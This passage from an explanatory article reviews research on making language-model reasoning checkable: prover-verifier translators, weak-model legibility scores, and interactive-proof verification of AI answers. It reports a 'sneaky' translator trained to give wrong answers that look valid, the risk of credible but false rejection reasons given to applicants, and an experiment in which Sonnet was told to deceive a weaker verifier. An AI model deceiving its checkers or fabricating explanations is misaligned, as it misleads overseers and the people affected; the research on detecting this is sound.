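|---|---|---|
| Faithful translator, before training | 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
| Faithful translator, after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | 168 |
| Sneaky translator, after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | 126 |

After training, the faithful and sneaky versions contain the same calculation and differ mainly in the answer. The faithful version no longer includes the addition, the step that would show which answer is right. Anyone checking it has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the sum themselves. The verifier may have learned to do this too. If so, the faithful translator would gain nothing by writing the sum out. This is a single example, but Kim and Lee chose it to illustrate an improvement.

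Even a complete and correct translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. The translator is told to use the same reasoning, but its reward depends only on the answer. If the solver guessed, or made two errors that cancelled out, the translator could write a valid proof that shows no sign of the guess or the errors.

For a school mathematics problem, this hardly matters, since a valid proof is valid wherever it came from. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between legibility, which lets a reader check an answer, and explainability, which accounts for how the model arrived at it. But an applicant who wants to know why an employer's model rejected them needs explainability. A translator could give the applicant credible reasons for the rejection that played no part in the decision.

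### Measuring legibility with weaker models

Later work has tried to measure legibility without human checkers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) from 12 openly available models. They cut each trace off at many points and had a much smaller model finish the problem from each partial trace. A trace scores well if the smaller model often gets the right answer.

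Short traces weren't especially helpful. Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. Brevity is therefore a poor sign of legibility in this sense, which is another reason to be careful with the shorter translations above.

Roytburg and colleagues also write that the most accurate models rank lowest, which their table only partly supports. The two most accurate models ranked eleventh and ninth of 12, but the next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third. The overall correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was fairly weak, at −0.39.

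The measure also differs from checkability because the researchers used only traces that led to correct answers, so the small model never had to reject a wrong answer. A confident, well-organised argument for a false answer might help a small model reach that answer just as easily. The measure did partly predict how well weak models can verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but less so when the reasoning depends on facts. The study didn't compare models trained with and without a prover-verifier game, so it can't show whether the game would raise the score.

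### Checking answers without more training

Other work leaves the models' weights unchanged and focuses on the checking procedure. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) has one language model question another. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person could do the questioning. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents prove claims to fixed computer programs.

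| Study | Verifier | Is there a guarantee against every prover? | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedoc and colleagues | A language model | No | Average accuracy of accepted answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | A person, in theory | Yes, if the assumed limits on checking errors hold | How often a language model accepted wrong answers |
| Shu and colleagues | A computer program | Yes | How often agents proved true claims |

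In Sedoc and colleagues' procedure, the prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

The system was tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. It reported 77 percent of its answers, and 84.2 percent of those were right. Only 52.2 percent of the answers it withheld were right, so the verifier's decisions helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A simpler method, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and reported only unanimous answers, was more accurate. It was right on 91.5 percent of the questions it covered, though it covered slightly fewer of them, 72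 percent. The prover-verifier dialogue used fewer model calls, about three per question instead of eight.

The verifier has to know enough to ask useful questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, 15.2 percent of the answers the same pair accepted were correct, compared with about 22 percent of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 59 percent of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 31 percent of the others.

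As Zhang and colleagues point out, noticing such a reversal requires knowing the right answers, because it means comparing the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues nevertheless describe the reversal as a warning sign that requires no known answers. The procedure also assumes that the prover is honestly defending its best answer.

### What a person would have to check

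Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. Suppose a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, no speaker can have two sessions at once), picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, each check has a known chance of finding it, whatever the model writes.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

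$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. If the person accepts only once the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, even if the prover adapts its answers during the review.

The guarantee can require many checks. Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements, only one of which fails, and the organiser performs 90 percent of checks correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of up to 0.991, and reaching 20 takes 332 passed checks. If every mistaken check led to a rejection, a valid schedule would almost never pass that many.

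Other claims are easier to check in this way. A person can check a large matrix multiplication by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. Each check exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In an example with invented figures for human error, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for multiplying the matrices once by hand. The study had no human participants, so how reliably people would perform either check is unknown.

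Zhang and colleagues tested deception between language models, but without the checks that the theorem requires. They instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1 percent of these answers, or 9.1 percent when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. When Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong initial answers, or about 15 percent. Deliberate deception may look less successful because Sonnet defended wrong answers to every question, including easy ones, while honest mistakes tend to be on hard ones. These rates are averages for two prompts and one pair of models, so another prover might fool Haiku much more often.

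### Agents as provers

Human error no longer matters when the verifier is a program that performs every check correctly. *Merlin-Bench*, a test by Shu and colleagues, has 100 cases with such a verifier. In some, the agent sends a single certificate, like the factors of 8,633. In others, it has to answer a series of questions or write a proof for established verification software.

In one of the interactive cases, the agent, as prover, claims that two networks of points have different patterns of connections. The program secretly picks one of the networks and shuffles the names of its points, and the prover must identify which network it was. A capable prover can always tell if the patterns differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is about one in 8 million. Shu and colleagues require the interactive protocols to be at least this safe against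 any prover.

All of the agents' claims were true, so the scores measure only how often the agents could prove them. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 62 of the 100 claims on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra proved 41. Removing software tools lowered Sol's score on 18 selected cases from 12 to 2. In 8 of the 40 interactive cases, Sol found the right method but failed to complete the proof. Practical advice, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score on those 40 cases from 9 to 14.

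A proof can be safe in this way without being legible. Someone who reads the 23 questions and answers about the shuffled networks can be almost certain that the networks differ without knowing where they differ.
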